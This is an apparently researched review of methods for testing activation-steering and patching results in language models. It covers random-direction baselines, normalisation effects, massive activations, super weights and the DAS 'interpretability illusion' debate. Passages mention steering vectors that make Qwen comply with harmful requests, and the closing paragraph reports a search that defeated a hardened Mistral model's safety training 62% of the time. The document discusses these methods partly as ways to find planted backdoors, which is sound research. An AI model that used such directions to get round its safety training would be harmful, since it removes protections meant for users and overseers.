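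The differences are small, though, and the interval for MELBO only just excludes 2. MELBO also has an advantage over contrastive directions because it searches for peaks in the network's response, and any mixture will do worse around a sharp peak, whether or not the peak is a feature. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents, they found some that did not behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a feature.

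Even a meaningful direction may not have a larger effect than a random one on a particular input. In Gemma-2-9B, directions for wealth and gender had a larger median effect than random ones, and at every angle each beat the random baseline on at least 63% of the 30 inputs tested. At some angles, then, random directions may have had an equal or larger effect on up to 37% of the inputs.

In other experiments, the kind of effect separates features from random directions better than its size does. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested 50 uniformly random directions at each of three layers, scaled to match the peak activations of SAE features. Of these, 72%, 60% and 40% affected the model's text enough to pass the study's filter. Among those that passed, 69%, 77% and 85% were classed as "indistinct", meaning they had no consistent effect across prompts, compared with 21% to 26% of the SAE features.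 Some SAE features brought out the model's assistant persona, but none of the random directions did. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the SAE features had passed extra selection steps, but a filter based on visible effect alone would have let through a lot of noise.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also finds that models respond selectively to concept vectors. The models had to report which of ten input positions an experimenter had disturbed. When the disturbance was a uniformly random vector matched in length to a concept vector, accuracy was 0.84% for a Qwen model, 6.71% for a Llama model and zero for a Gemma model, far lower than with concept vectors. The models reported a disturbance no more often with these random vectors than with no disturbance. This rules out a detector that responds to any sufficiently large disturbance, but covariance-matched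 vectors would be a harder test.

### Many directions, one behaviour

Even a direction that has a larger effect than every baseline may share its pathway with other directions. In 2024, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner started from a MELBO vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code. They trained new vectors at layer 8 to reproduce the state that this vector caused at layer 16, and kept each one perpendicular to all the others. More than 800 of them made the model write code, even when the prompt was unrelated to programming.

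The model might have hundreds of pathways for writing code, or it might have one that many directions can reach. The simplest version of the one-pathway reading is that every vector works because it contains a little of a single "code" direction $d$. Geometry puts a limit on this. If $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are perpendicular unit vectors, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d\cdot v_i)^2\le 1$$

so their squared cosines with $d$ average at most $1/n$. With 800 vectors, at least one must have a cosine of 0.035 or less. The new vectors needed a length of around 20, so such a vector pushes the model by at most 0.7 along $d$. But a uniformly random vector of length 20 in this model's 2,048 dimensions typically has a component of 0.44 along $d$, and about one in 18 has a component above 0.7 with the right sign. If 0.7 were enough, about one in 18 random vectors of that length should make the model write code. This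 would be easy to check, and seems unlikely given how rarely random vectors produced anything coherent in Mack's experiments.

A pathway can also respond to many input directions. If it reads from a space of $k$ dimensions, the average squared projection of the vectors onto that space can be as high as $k/n$. The space would need at least 98 dimensions for each of the 800 vectors to have a component of 7 in it, which is the length of the original MELBO vector. That is a lot for one pathway, but far fewer than 800 separate mechanisms. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner also trained the vectors to produce the same state at layer 16. The model therefore does the same thing for all of them after that layer, so any separate pathways must lie between layers 8 and 16.

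The average of the first 20 vectors only made the model refuse. But averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length about 4.5, and individual vectors had already stopped working at length 7. When Goldman-Wetzler scaled such averages back up to the original length, the model produced code again. Each of the 20 vectors still contributes a length of only about 4.5 to the rescaled average, which should be too little to activate separate pathways with separate thresholds. The contributions therefore probably add up in something shared. For other behaviours, such as complying with harmful requests, the rescaled averages gave more mixed results.

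The 240 vectors in *Deep causal transcoding* that made Qwen1.5-7B-Chat comply with harmful requests are a different case, because they overlap. The absolute cosine between pairs averages 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.19, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012. The mean squared cosine between pairs is therefore about 0.17, so some single direction has a mean squared cosine of at least 0.17 with the whole set. That is about 40 times the maximum possible for 240 perpendicular vectors. A substantial shared component could therefore explain much of their common effect.

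Independent noise around a single true direction probably doesn't explain all the differences among the 240 vectors. If it did, Mack expected that averaging the vectors and rescaling the result would beat every individual vector. The average did better than the typical vector but worse than the best one. When Mack removed directions from the model instead of adding them, however, removing the average worked better than removing any single vector. The vectors seem to share a component that affects refusal, but also to differ in ways that change how well they work.

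The number of high-gain directions is a poor estimate of the number of pathways. MELBO requires each new vector to be perpendicular to the others, but 800 such vectors can still lead to the same state eight layers later.

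## Large effects caused by normalisation, outliers and scale

Many directions can also have a common effect for reasons other than a shared pathway. Every block of a transformer is sensitive to the norm of the residual stream, and most language models depend on a few very large activations and a few individual weights. A perturbation that disrupts any of these can change the output greatly, regardless of what its direction encodes.

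### Normalisation

Before an attention or MLP block takes input from the residual stream, the model rescales it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the formula that Llama and many later models use, leaving out a learned scale:

$$\operatorname{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The block's input always has length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, so if one component takes up more of that length, the others must take up less.

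If an experimenter adds a vector that is perpendicular to the activation and three times as long, the sum is $\sqrt{1+9}$, or about 3.16, times as long as the original activation. Normalisation then divides by 3.16 times as much as before, so every component of the original reaches the block at about 32% of its former size, whatever the added vector encodes.

An attention score multiplies a query from one position by a key from another. If the experimenter adds the vector at every position, the original content shrinks in both, and its part of each score falls to about 10%. If the added vector is still present at the final normalisation, a 6-logit lead for the top word over the next most likely word shrinks to 1.9, and odds of 400 to 1 become 7 to 1. The prediction becomes far less certain even if no component responds to the added vector.

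When a perpendicular push is $r$ times as long as the activation, normalisation shrinks the other components to $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ of their size. They lose 29% when $r$ is 1 but only 0.5% when $r$ is 0.1. For small pushes the loss grows with $r^2$, so the Jacobian does not capture it. The shrinkage is therefore mainly a danger in searches that use long pushes and reward any downstream change. Normalisation is unlikely to explain Power Steering's later results, because Ayyub's rescaled pushes would shrink the other components by only about 6%. Ayyub chose the rescaling to cope with norms that differ about fiftyfold between layers.

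At the other extreme, when the push is very large, the pushed vector makes up almost all of the input to every later block, and the predictions stop depending on the prompt. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive the next-token probabilities in this limit in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They also prove, for a simplified model, that most words' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as the push grows, including most words that belong to the concept the vector encodes. A result at a single push size can therefore mislead even when the vector has a clear meaning.

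### Checking for a normalisation effect

The easiest check for shrinkage is to compare the effects of adding $v$ and $-v$. If $v$ is perpendicular to the activation, both change its length equally, so an effect that comes only from shrinkage should be the same for both. But if $v$ has a cosine of 0.3 with the activation and is three times as long, normalisation shrinks the original components to 29% of their size when $v$ is added and 35% when $-v$ is added. Equal effects don't prove shrinkage either, because a real pathway might respond to the square of a signal.

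The experimenter can also replace the original vector with others of equal length, including covariance-matched ones. These should have the same cosine with the activation as the original vector, or they will change the activation's length by a different amount. If all the vectors have about the same effect, the content of the original probably doesn't matter.

A more direct check holds the normalisation factor fixed. The experimenter records $\lVert h\rVert$ at every later block in an undisturbed run and divides by those recorded values in the disturbed run. If the effect disappears, it came from the change in the factor. But the blocks then receive inputs up to 3.16 times their normal length, which could cause new problems. The opposite test is also useful. It shrinks each block's normal input to 32% of its length, without adding any vector, to see whether shrinkage alone reproduces the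 effect.

Rescaling the pushed activation to its original length does not provide a similar control. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) points out that the rescaled and unrescaled vectors have the same direction after normalisation, so the original components are equally small in both. At high steering strengths, strictly preserving the length could also damage the model's predictions more than letting it grow.

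Normalisation can hide an effect as well as create one. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors trained at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked worse than those trained at neighbouring layers. Inserting the vector just after the next layer's normalisation, instead of before it, largely closed the gap. A low gain may therefore only reflect where the vector was inserted.

### The same push in different models

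For a tiny perpendicular push, the change in a block's input is $\sqrt d/\lVert h\rVert$ times the size of the push. A push of fixed size therefore has less effect where the residual stream is longer. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports that storing a Qwen model's weights in four bits raised the length of its activations at layer 10 from about 50 to about 430. A push of 60 in the four-bit model and a push of 2 in a Llama model were each about 14% of the stream's length, and they had similar effects.

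Differences in scale can produce a false finding. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) first steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with unscaled vectors, and larger models seemed steadily easier to steer. But the vectors were between 12% and 27% as long as the residual stream, with no clear relation to model size. The trend disappeared when Wu and colleagues either corrected the units, measured the concept's words against a control concept's words, or chose the layer and strength on separate concepts. With better measurements, steering worked at every size, although a moderate upward trend is still possible given their data.

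### Massive activations and attention sinks

The norm of the residual stream varies enormously even within one prompt. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a LLaMA2-7B hidden state were far larger than the rest. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These massive activations always appeared in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

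Sun, Chen and colleagues then changed only these values, at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero made perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, too large to compute. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average over 100 texts, instead of to zero, left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. The model's performance therefore depends on these values being present, but hardly on how they vary between texts.

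The effect of zeroing massive activations varies between models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeated the comparison between zeroing them and setting them to their average on a wider range of models. In one model, perplexity was about 9,000 with zeroing and 5.1 with the average. In another, it was 30.6 with zeroing and 30.4 with the average.

Massive activations are closely tied to the most amplified direction of a single block. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) approximated the MLP block of LLaMA2-7B's second layer with a matrix, then fed each of the matrix's right singular vectors through the real block. Only the leading vector produced an output with an enormous norm. Tokens at the start of a text have a large component along this direction, and the block raises their average norm from 3.5 to 932.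 When the same tokens are in second position, most have a much smaller component and their norms stay in the usual range. Removing the component eliminated the high-norm tokens, but the model then wrote poor text.

The network strongly amplifies this direction, uses it on every input and depends on it, but the direction's effect is nearly the same regardless of the text. Across 1,000 samples, the average angle between the high-norm activations was only 3.1 degrees.

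A search for high gain could easily find the direction that triggers massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, a block in the seventh of 36 layers creates these activations and blocks in the last two layers cancel them. If the search had its source in the first six layers and its target in the middle of the network, the direction's gain would be huge at the target layer but much smaller at the end. Comparing the vectors from such a search with the trigger direction would show whether the search had found it.

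Researchers still disagree about how the trigger works. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe a block that squares the component along one direction and amplifies the result. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an approximation behind such accounts holds in only a few models, and attributes the trigger to a single channel of the block's input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to one layer, and links them to that layer's normalisation and weights.

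There is better evidence about their later effects. A few values dominate a high-norm token's vector, so normalisation turns it into nearly the same vector every time, which gives attention heads a fixed target. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to that head. Many heads put it on these high-norm tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words instead of distant text.

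They also trained 7-billion-parameter models with altered designs to test whether language modelling requires massive activations or attention sinks. Adding a second normalisation at each block's output cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity fell from 10.1 to 9.8 and sinks remained about as common. Giving each attention channel a gate controlled by the current activation almost eliminated the sinks, also without raising perplexity. Models can therefore learn the task without massive activations, even though removing them from a trained model may make its performance collapse.

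Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that massive activations also keep a network's state away from the thresholds at which its units switch on or off, so that small disturbances have less effect. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations reduced the share of predictions that survived an adversarial attack from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random ones reduced it only to 57%. Zeroing the largest four also cut accuracy without an attack from 63% to 26%, so some of the fragility may come from general damage. If Fahradyan and colleagues are right, though, massive activations partly explain why most pushes fade, and disturbing them could raise the gain of many unrelated directions at once.

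### Super weights

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced the massive activations of Llama-7B to a single "super weight" in the MLP block of an early layer. Setting it to zero cut average accuracy on a set of tests from 70% to 35% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other very large weights left accuracy at 69%. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9%.

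Yu and colleagues also removed the weight but restored the massive activation it normally creates. This recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways, perhaps through its smaller effects on other tokens.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) replicated the main result but found that size alone does not identify these weights. Removing the weights caused perplexity collapse in all five models for which they used Yu and colleagues' coordinates. In five other models, they chose weights by size, and removing those weights had no measurable effect. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes in every one of 1,000 texts, which suggests that they play a general role in the model.

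Subramanian and colleagues then tested whether training super weights helps a model learn something new. They trained OLMo-1B on a science quiz, changing only 4,096 of the weights they had identified. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 26%, roughly what guessing would score. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%. A model can therefore depend on a weight for a task even if training that weight doesn't improve its performance.

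### Necessary for nearly everything

These structures are important, since models develop them in training and use them on ordinary inputs, and their performance often collapses without them. LLaMA2-7B's trigger direction fits Mack and Turner's high-impact principle very well.

It would be a mistake to attribute such a direction to the prompt's task. If a search on an arithmetic prompt finds the trigger direction, a search on a prompt about taming cats may well find it too. Two simple ways to catch this mistake are to repeat the search on unrelated prompts and to check whether removing the direction harms performance on unrelated tasks just as much.

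Zeroing a direction doesn't show whether the network needs a constant there or information about the particular input, so it also helps to test setting the direction to its average. If zeroing breaks a task but using the average doesn't, the network needs only the constant for that task.

### The size of the subspace

Researchers sometimes perturb a subspace (a set of directions) instead of one direction, and a large subspace has an advantage. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) splits the residual stream into perpendicular parts. Guda first sets aside the output direction of the word the model is about to predict. Of what is left, D contains up to 12 directions along which activations vary most between prompts, S contains the next group of up to 16, and F contains the thousands of remaining dimensions.

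Guda disturbed each part once, at an early layer in each of ten chat models, and measured the KL divergence of the next-token predictions. Scrambling F had 50 to 1,000 times the effect of any intervention on D or S. It produced an average KL divergence of 2.8, compared with 0.052 for a random rotation of D. F therefore looks by far the most important.

But F has about 1,000 times as many dimensions as D, which had only about four in this experiment. If every dimension contributed equally and the contributions added up, scrambling F should have had about 1,000 times the effect of rotating D, but the effect was only 54 times as large. KL divergence is not strictly additive for large changes, but the comparison suggests that a typical dimension of D has more influence than one of F. Guda likewise attributes F's dominance to its size and gives D and S more weight per dimension.

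A fairer control is a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Guda used one in a later experiment, which rotated part of the stream at every step while the model wrote. Rotating 12 dimensions of D made the model give a different kind of response, such as writing advice instead of a story, in 42% of cases. Rotating 12 random dimensions, which would lie almost entirely in F, did so in 1.5% of cases.

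### How the output measure changes the ranking

Even with equal sizes and lengths, the ranking of directions depends on where and how researchers measure the effect. The distance between activations can be especially misleading when some of them are massive. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation varies between texts with a standard deviation of 141, about three times the length of an ordinary token's activation vector after the second layer. Yet replacing this activation with its average has almost no effect on the model's predictions.

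The following made-up example compares four pushes of equal size. The logit column shows how much each push changes the gap between the affected word and its main rival. The values in the last column hold if the model always writes the most probable word.

| Effect of the push | Activation distance | Change in logit gap | KL divergence | Next word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Raises a massive activation that a later block cancels | 100 | 0 | 0 | Same |
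| Raises a word's probability from one in a billion to one in a million | 3 | 6.9 | 0.000001 | Same |
| Lowers the top word from 90% to 60%, in favour of one rival | 5 | 1.8 | 0.23 | Same |
| Lowers the top word from 51% to 49%, in favour of one rival | 1 | 0.08 | 0.0008 | Different |

A different push ranks first on each measure. The third push has almost 300 times the KL divergence of the fourth, but only the fourth changes the text.

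Real models show similar disagreements. When Subramanian and colleagues removed OLMo-7B's super weights, its perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73% to 61%. The model only had to rank four given answers, and it could still do this fairly well after losing most of its ability to predict text.

Guda's experiments on D and S also gave different results at different stages. Rotating either one once, at an early layer, had a similar effect on the next-token predictions. Later layers repaired much of the damage, and in eight of the ten models D was within 2 degrees of its original direction by the second-to-last layer. When Guda instead rotated each part at every step, at a later layer, the text changed after about one token for D and about six for S. The two experiments differ in more than what they measured, so the measure alone can't explain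 the contrast, but the first experiment alone would not have shown the difference between D and S.

Auditors mostly care about the text a model writes, so they should measure that text. A broad measure such as KL divergence is a poor test of a claim about a particular pathway, because changes outside that pathway can easily affect it. To test whether a direction belongs to an arithmetic pathway, it is better to measure the logit gap between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one, because a general loss of certainty would shrink that gap but rarely reverse it.

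## Large effects through pathways a network does not normally use

An intervention can change the logit gap an experimenter cares about through components that are inactive when the network performs the task on its own. This can happen even in activation patching, where every inserted value comes from a real run of the model.

### How a patch can activate an idle direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a form of patching that replaces only the part of an activation along one direction $v$. If two prompts produce activations $h_A$ and $h_B$, patching from the first into the second gives

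$$h_B'=h_B+\big(v\cdot(h_A-h_B)\big)\,v$$

Suppose that the activations on two prompts differ along a direction $a$, but no later component responds to $a$. Later components do respond to a perpendicular direction $b$, but the activations have the same value along $b$ on both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call $a$ disconnected and $b$ dormant. Patching along either direction alone does not change the output, because later components do not respond to $a$ and the patch along $b$ replaces a value with an identical one.

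Now the experimenter patches along $v=(a+b)/\sqrt2$. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two activations along $a$. Their difference along $v$ is then $\delta/\sqrt2$, so

$$h_B'-h_B=\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}=\frac{\delta}{2}\,a+\frac{\delta}{2}\,b$$

Only the second term affects later components. The patch has turned a difference with no downstream effect into a movement along $b$ that neither prompt produces. Patching along a direction at an angle $\alpha$ from $a$ moves the activation along $b$ by $\delta\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest when the direction is an equal mixture of $a$ and $b$.

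Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, its three hidden units take the values $(x,0,x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, with a value of zero for every input. Patching along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2×2+1 = 5, the same as if the third unit had been patched.

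A transformer's MLP blocks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and the text breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should add "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode the position of the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to predict the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing.

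They then used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They trained one direction in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The patches came from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model predict the wrong name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit gap between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

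| What the experimenter patches | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---:|---:|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so there they removed the part that the three main name-choosing heads ignore.

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, removing the direction's disconnected part eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction inside an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This direction had an even larger effect. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so a trained direction can have a large effect there regardless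 of what the MLP has learned.

They found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a single MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in layers where patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They also showed that such a patch is nearly equivalent to a common fact-editing method that makes a small change to an MLP's output weights. This would explain an earlier finding that these edits can work in layers where the model doesn't seem to store the fact. Someone who only wants to change a fact may not mind using a dormant direction, but the edit's success doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

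### Is this an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think directions like these reflect how networks represent information. They argue that inputs naturally vary, usually at least partly, along directions that the next component ignores, so even a faithful direction may have a large disconnected part.

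Wu and colleagues support this with the copying network, where Makelov and colleagues accept that the third unit carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 with this shorter vector, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The third unit keeps only 20% of its effect, so it seems to fail the test meant to identify illusions.

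That calculation omits a step that Makelov and colleagues included in their test, which was to rescale the remaining vector to length 1. Rescaling makes the output 5, so the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues mention this step but mistakenly say that it would make the loss of effect larger. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because the network has only one output, and removing the disconnected part from any direction that affects that output leaves a vector along the same line. The example therefore supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that this test can't settle the matter alone, but for a different reason.

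They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, although the model normally completes about 91% of the sentences correctly. As they point out, halving a logit gap could mean lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average gap here was about 3.5, so the patch reduced the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Several components share the work in this circuit, so a shift of that size from one component is substantial.

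Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction that simply makes the model output "Rome" would pass the test. The name experiment avoids this problem by testing directions on new names and sentence templates.

Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no agreed definition of the true explanation to compare with. The MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel. In the construction above, patching along $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ moves $b$ by $-\delta/2$, exactly opposing the first patch. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves more generally that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. If that holds in GPT-2, the rest of the MLP activation contributes about −55 percentage points.

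But opposing effects don't require opposing mechanisms. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the negative part may only undo the movement along $b$ that the positive part introduced. Together with the random-weights result, this makes Makelov and colleagues' interpretation more plausible for the MLP. Wu and colleagues are still right that a disconnected part doesn't discredit a direction, and a comparison with the whole activation is more informative.

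The size of the effect also depends on the training objective. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, DAS was trained with an objective that rewards larger effects. Patching the subspace it found then had more effect than patching the whole activation at most places inside the networks tested, including places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Training DAS to match a target effect instead removed most of the excess.

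MELBO also selects for larger effects, but it doesn't need a disconnected direction to produce them. In patching, the difference between two real activations limits the size of the change, so the patch has to use the difference along $a$ to move the activation along $b$. In MELBO, the experimenter sets the size, so the search can move the activation along $b$ directly. The search therefore doesn't inherently favor directions that ordinary inputs use.

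### Leaving the natural range of activations

Grant and colleagues show why interventions easily produce unnatural activations. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. An intervention that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. In real models, they measured departures from natural activations for averaged differences, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and distributed alignment search.

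To show how this can mislead, they built a small network with three hidden units that answers "A" if any unit is active. Some natural A inputs activate only unit 1, and the rest activate only unit 2. Natural B inputs also come in two kinds, and neither activates any unit. Adding the average difference between A and B activations makes the network answer "A" for both kinds of B input. One kind now activates unit 1, as some natural A inputs do, but the other activates unit 3, which no natural input activates. An experimenter who checked only the answer would count both results as confirmation that the added vector represents A.

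An unnatural activation can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, unit 3 also adds to the score for a third answer, "C". After the intervention, a context signal of 0.8 is enough to produce "C", although the same signal would be too weak on natural inputs. Tests with weaker signals would miss this effect.

Such a departure can be harmless or, in Grant and colleagues' term, pernicious, depending on the claim. An effect that runs through a hidden pathway may still be good evidence that the output can change, but it is poor evidence about how the network normally produces that output.

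They suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. In their example, this removes the effect that came through unit 3, which they take as confirmation that the effect was unnatural. But it also removes the effect that came through unit 1, because both altered activations move to the midpoint between the two kinds of A input, where no unit is active. Losing an effect this way therefore does not prove that it used a hidden pathway. Recording which units become active, which they also recommend, gives a clearer answer here.

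Their main remedy changes how DAS is trained. They average natural activations from inputs that already have the properties the patch should produce. During training, they penalise patched activations that lie far from this average or point in a different direction. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic classifier, training with the penalty alone reduced the distance between the distributions of patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on unfamiliar classes.

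Grant and colleagues warn that staying closer to natural activations reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it. Their penalty also requires examples of the state the patch should produce. A search for unknown behaviour has no such examples, so it can't use the penalty directly.

A simpler warning sign is an intervention much larger than the model's natural changes in activation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), steering vectors for particular tasks were about 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in two models. At the natural length, their effect was less than 2% of the effect of patching the target activations into all later layers. At the longer length, a steering vector for a different task worked better than the correct one in one model, scoring 0.67 against 0.54. In the other, a Llama model, directions for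 other purposes had little or no positive effect, so direction did matter. Even so, a vector that works only at many times the natural size is weak evidence of how the model normally does the task.

A stricter standard would require the altered activation to exactly match an activation that some prompt produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, steered activations almost never do. This standard is too strict to separate harmful interventions from harmless ones. Prompts are discrete but activation space is continuous, so even a tiny, harmless change will almost always produce an activation that no prompt produces. A useful test must check whether later components respond to the new activation as they would to a natural one.

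*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, automatically measures how far an activation lies from the natural average. It flags distances above 2, in units of natural variation. If the patch also has at least 10% of the original effect, the library labels the departure "pernicious".

Both thresholds need care. In 2,048 dimensions, ordinary activations from a Gaussian distribution lie about 45 units from the average, so the first threshold, a limit of 2, makes sense only in very few dimensions. The second threshold classifies any large effect outside the natural range as probably spurious, so it would also reject many of the rare behaviours an auditor is looking for.

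*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead moves activations along a curved surface, fitted to the model's natural activations on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" This produces outputs that resemble natural ones more closely than moving in a straight line does. MELBO and Power Steering both move activations in a straight line, so on tasks like this some of their strange outputs may come from leaving the surface.

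### Natural activations with an artificial connection

Even an activation within the natural range can give a misleading result. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an intervention on Pythia-1B to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb is singular (after "the man") or plural (after "the woman"). English has no such rule, so we wouldn't expect a competent model to use one, but the intervention made the model behave as if it followed one.

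It succeeded by connecting a direction that separates male from female subjects to one that controls verb number. The network may regularly use the second direction, unlike the dormant one in Makelov and colleagues' construction, and it also encodes gender for other purposes. Only the connection between the two directions is artificial, so checking that each is active on ordinary text would not reveal the problem.

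Sutter and colleagues found a more plausible-looking case in Llama 3.1 8B, because it involved carrying, a natural step in addition. They trained an intervention to control whether the model carries a 1 when adding two-digit numbers, and it worked well. But removing the two dimensions the intervention used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model therefore hardly needs those dimensions, unless other components compensate for their removal.

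They then set the activation to points across the two-dimensional space the intervention had learned. In both artificial cases, the inputs differed along one direction while the output changed along a perpendicular one. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up. This check therefore separated the artificial cases from a genuine one, although a single genuine case can't establish how reliable the check is.

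Standard DAS, which only rotates the activation space, was less successful on both tasks. Sutter and colleagues' version can also stretch two of the dimensions. In Makelov and colleagues' construction, rotation alone can move $b$ by at most half the difference in $a$, but stretching can amplify that difference as much as necessary. A more flexible search can therefore find larger effects without getting closer to the model's own computation.

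### Adversarial images

Before researchers began steering language models, they had a similar debate about image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Searching for such a change is much like searching for a high-gain direction, except that the source layer is the image.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial changes to images often exploit real patterns rather than meaningless quirks. These patterns are fragile and people can't recognise them, but they help a classifier predict the right answer on ordinary images.

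The main evidence came from training new classifiers on adversarial images. For example, researchers changed a picture of a dog until a classifier called it a cat, then labelled it "cat" even though it still looked like a dog. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) explains that classifiers trained only on such images could classify new, unaltered images well. The small changes must therefore have contained information useful for recognising real cats. Removing the fragile patterns from the training images made classifiers less vulnerable to attack but also less accurate on natural images.

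*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the mislabelled dataset. In one, the labels are random, so only the fragile patterns predict them. In the other, the labels follow a fixed rule, such as always labelling dogs as cats, so the visible patterns also predict them, though on real images those patterns predict the wrong class. Classifiers could still learn the fragile patterns from this version.

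Not all adversarial examples work this way. In a 2019 comment, "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not exploit predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. A classifier can therefore be vulnerable through quirks of its weights that don't help it classify, as well as through the patterns it normally uses.

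High-gain directions in language models are probably like fragile image patterns, which carry information that a model uses. A direction may carry such information even if pushing along it produces strange text, and a sensible change in the output could still be an accident. Researchers could therefore test whether ordinary activations along the direction predict anything relevant, as well as look for a counterpart in another training run.

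### When idle pathways are worth finding

Ordinary tests are likely to miss a pathway that stays idle during testing, and such a pathway could produce hidden or rare behaviour. Mack's search is useful for finding this behaviour because it is designed to include directions that ordinary behaviour doesn't depend on. A method that keeps every push close to familiar activations could exclude a planted backdoor along with the artefacts. In one test, Mack's search found directions that defeated the safety training of a specially hardened Mistral model, with a success rate of 62%.

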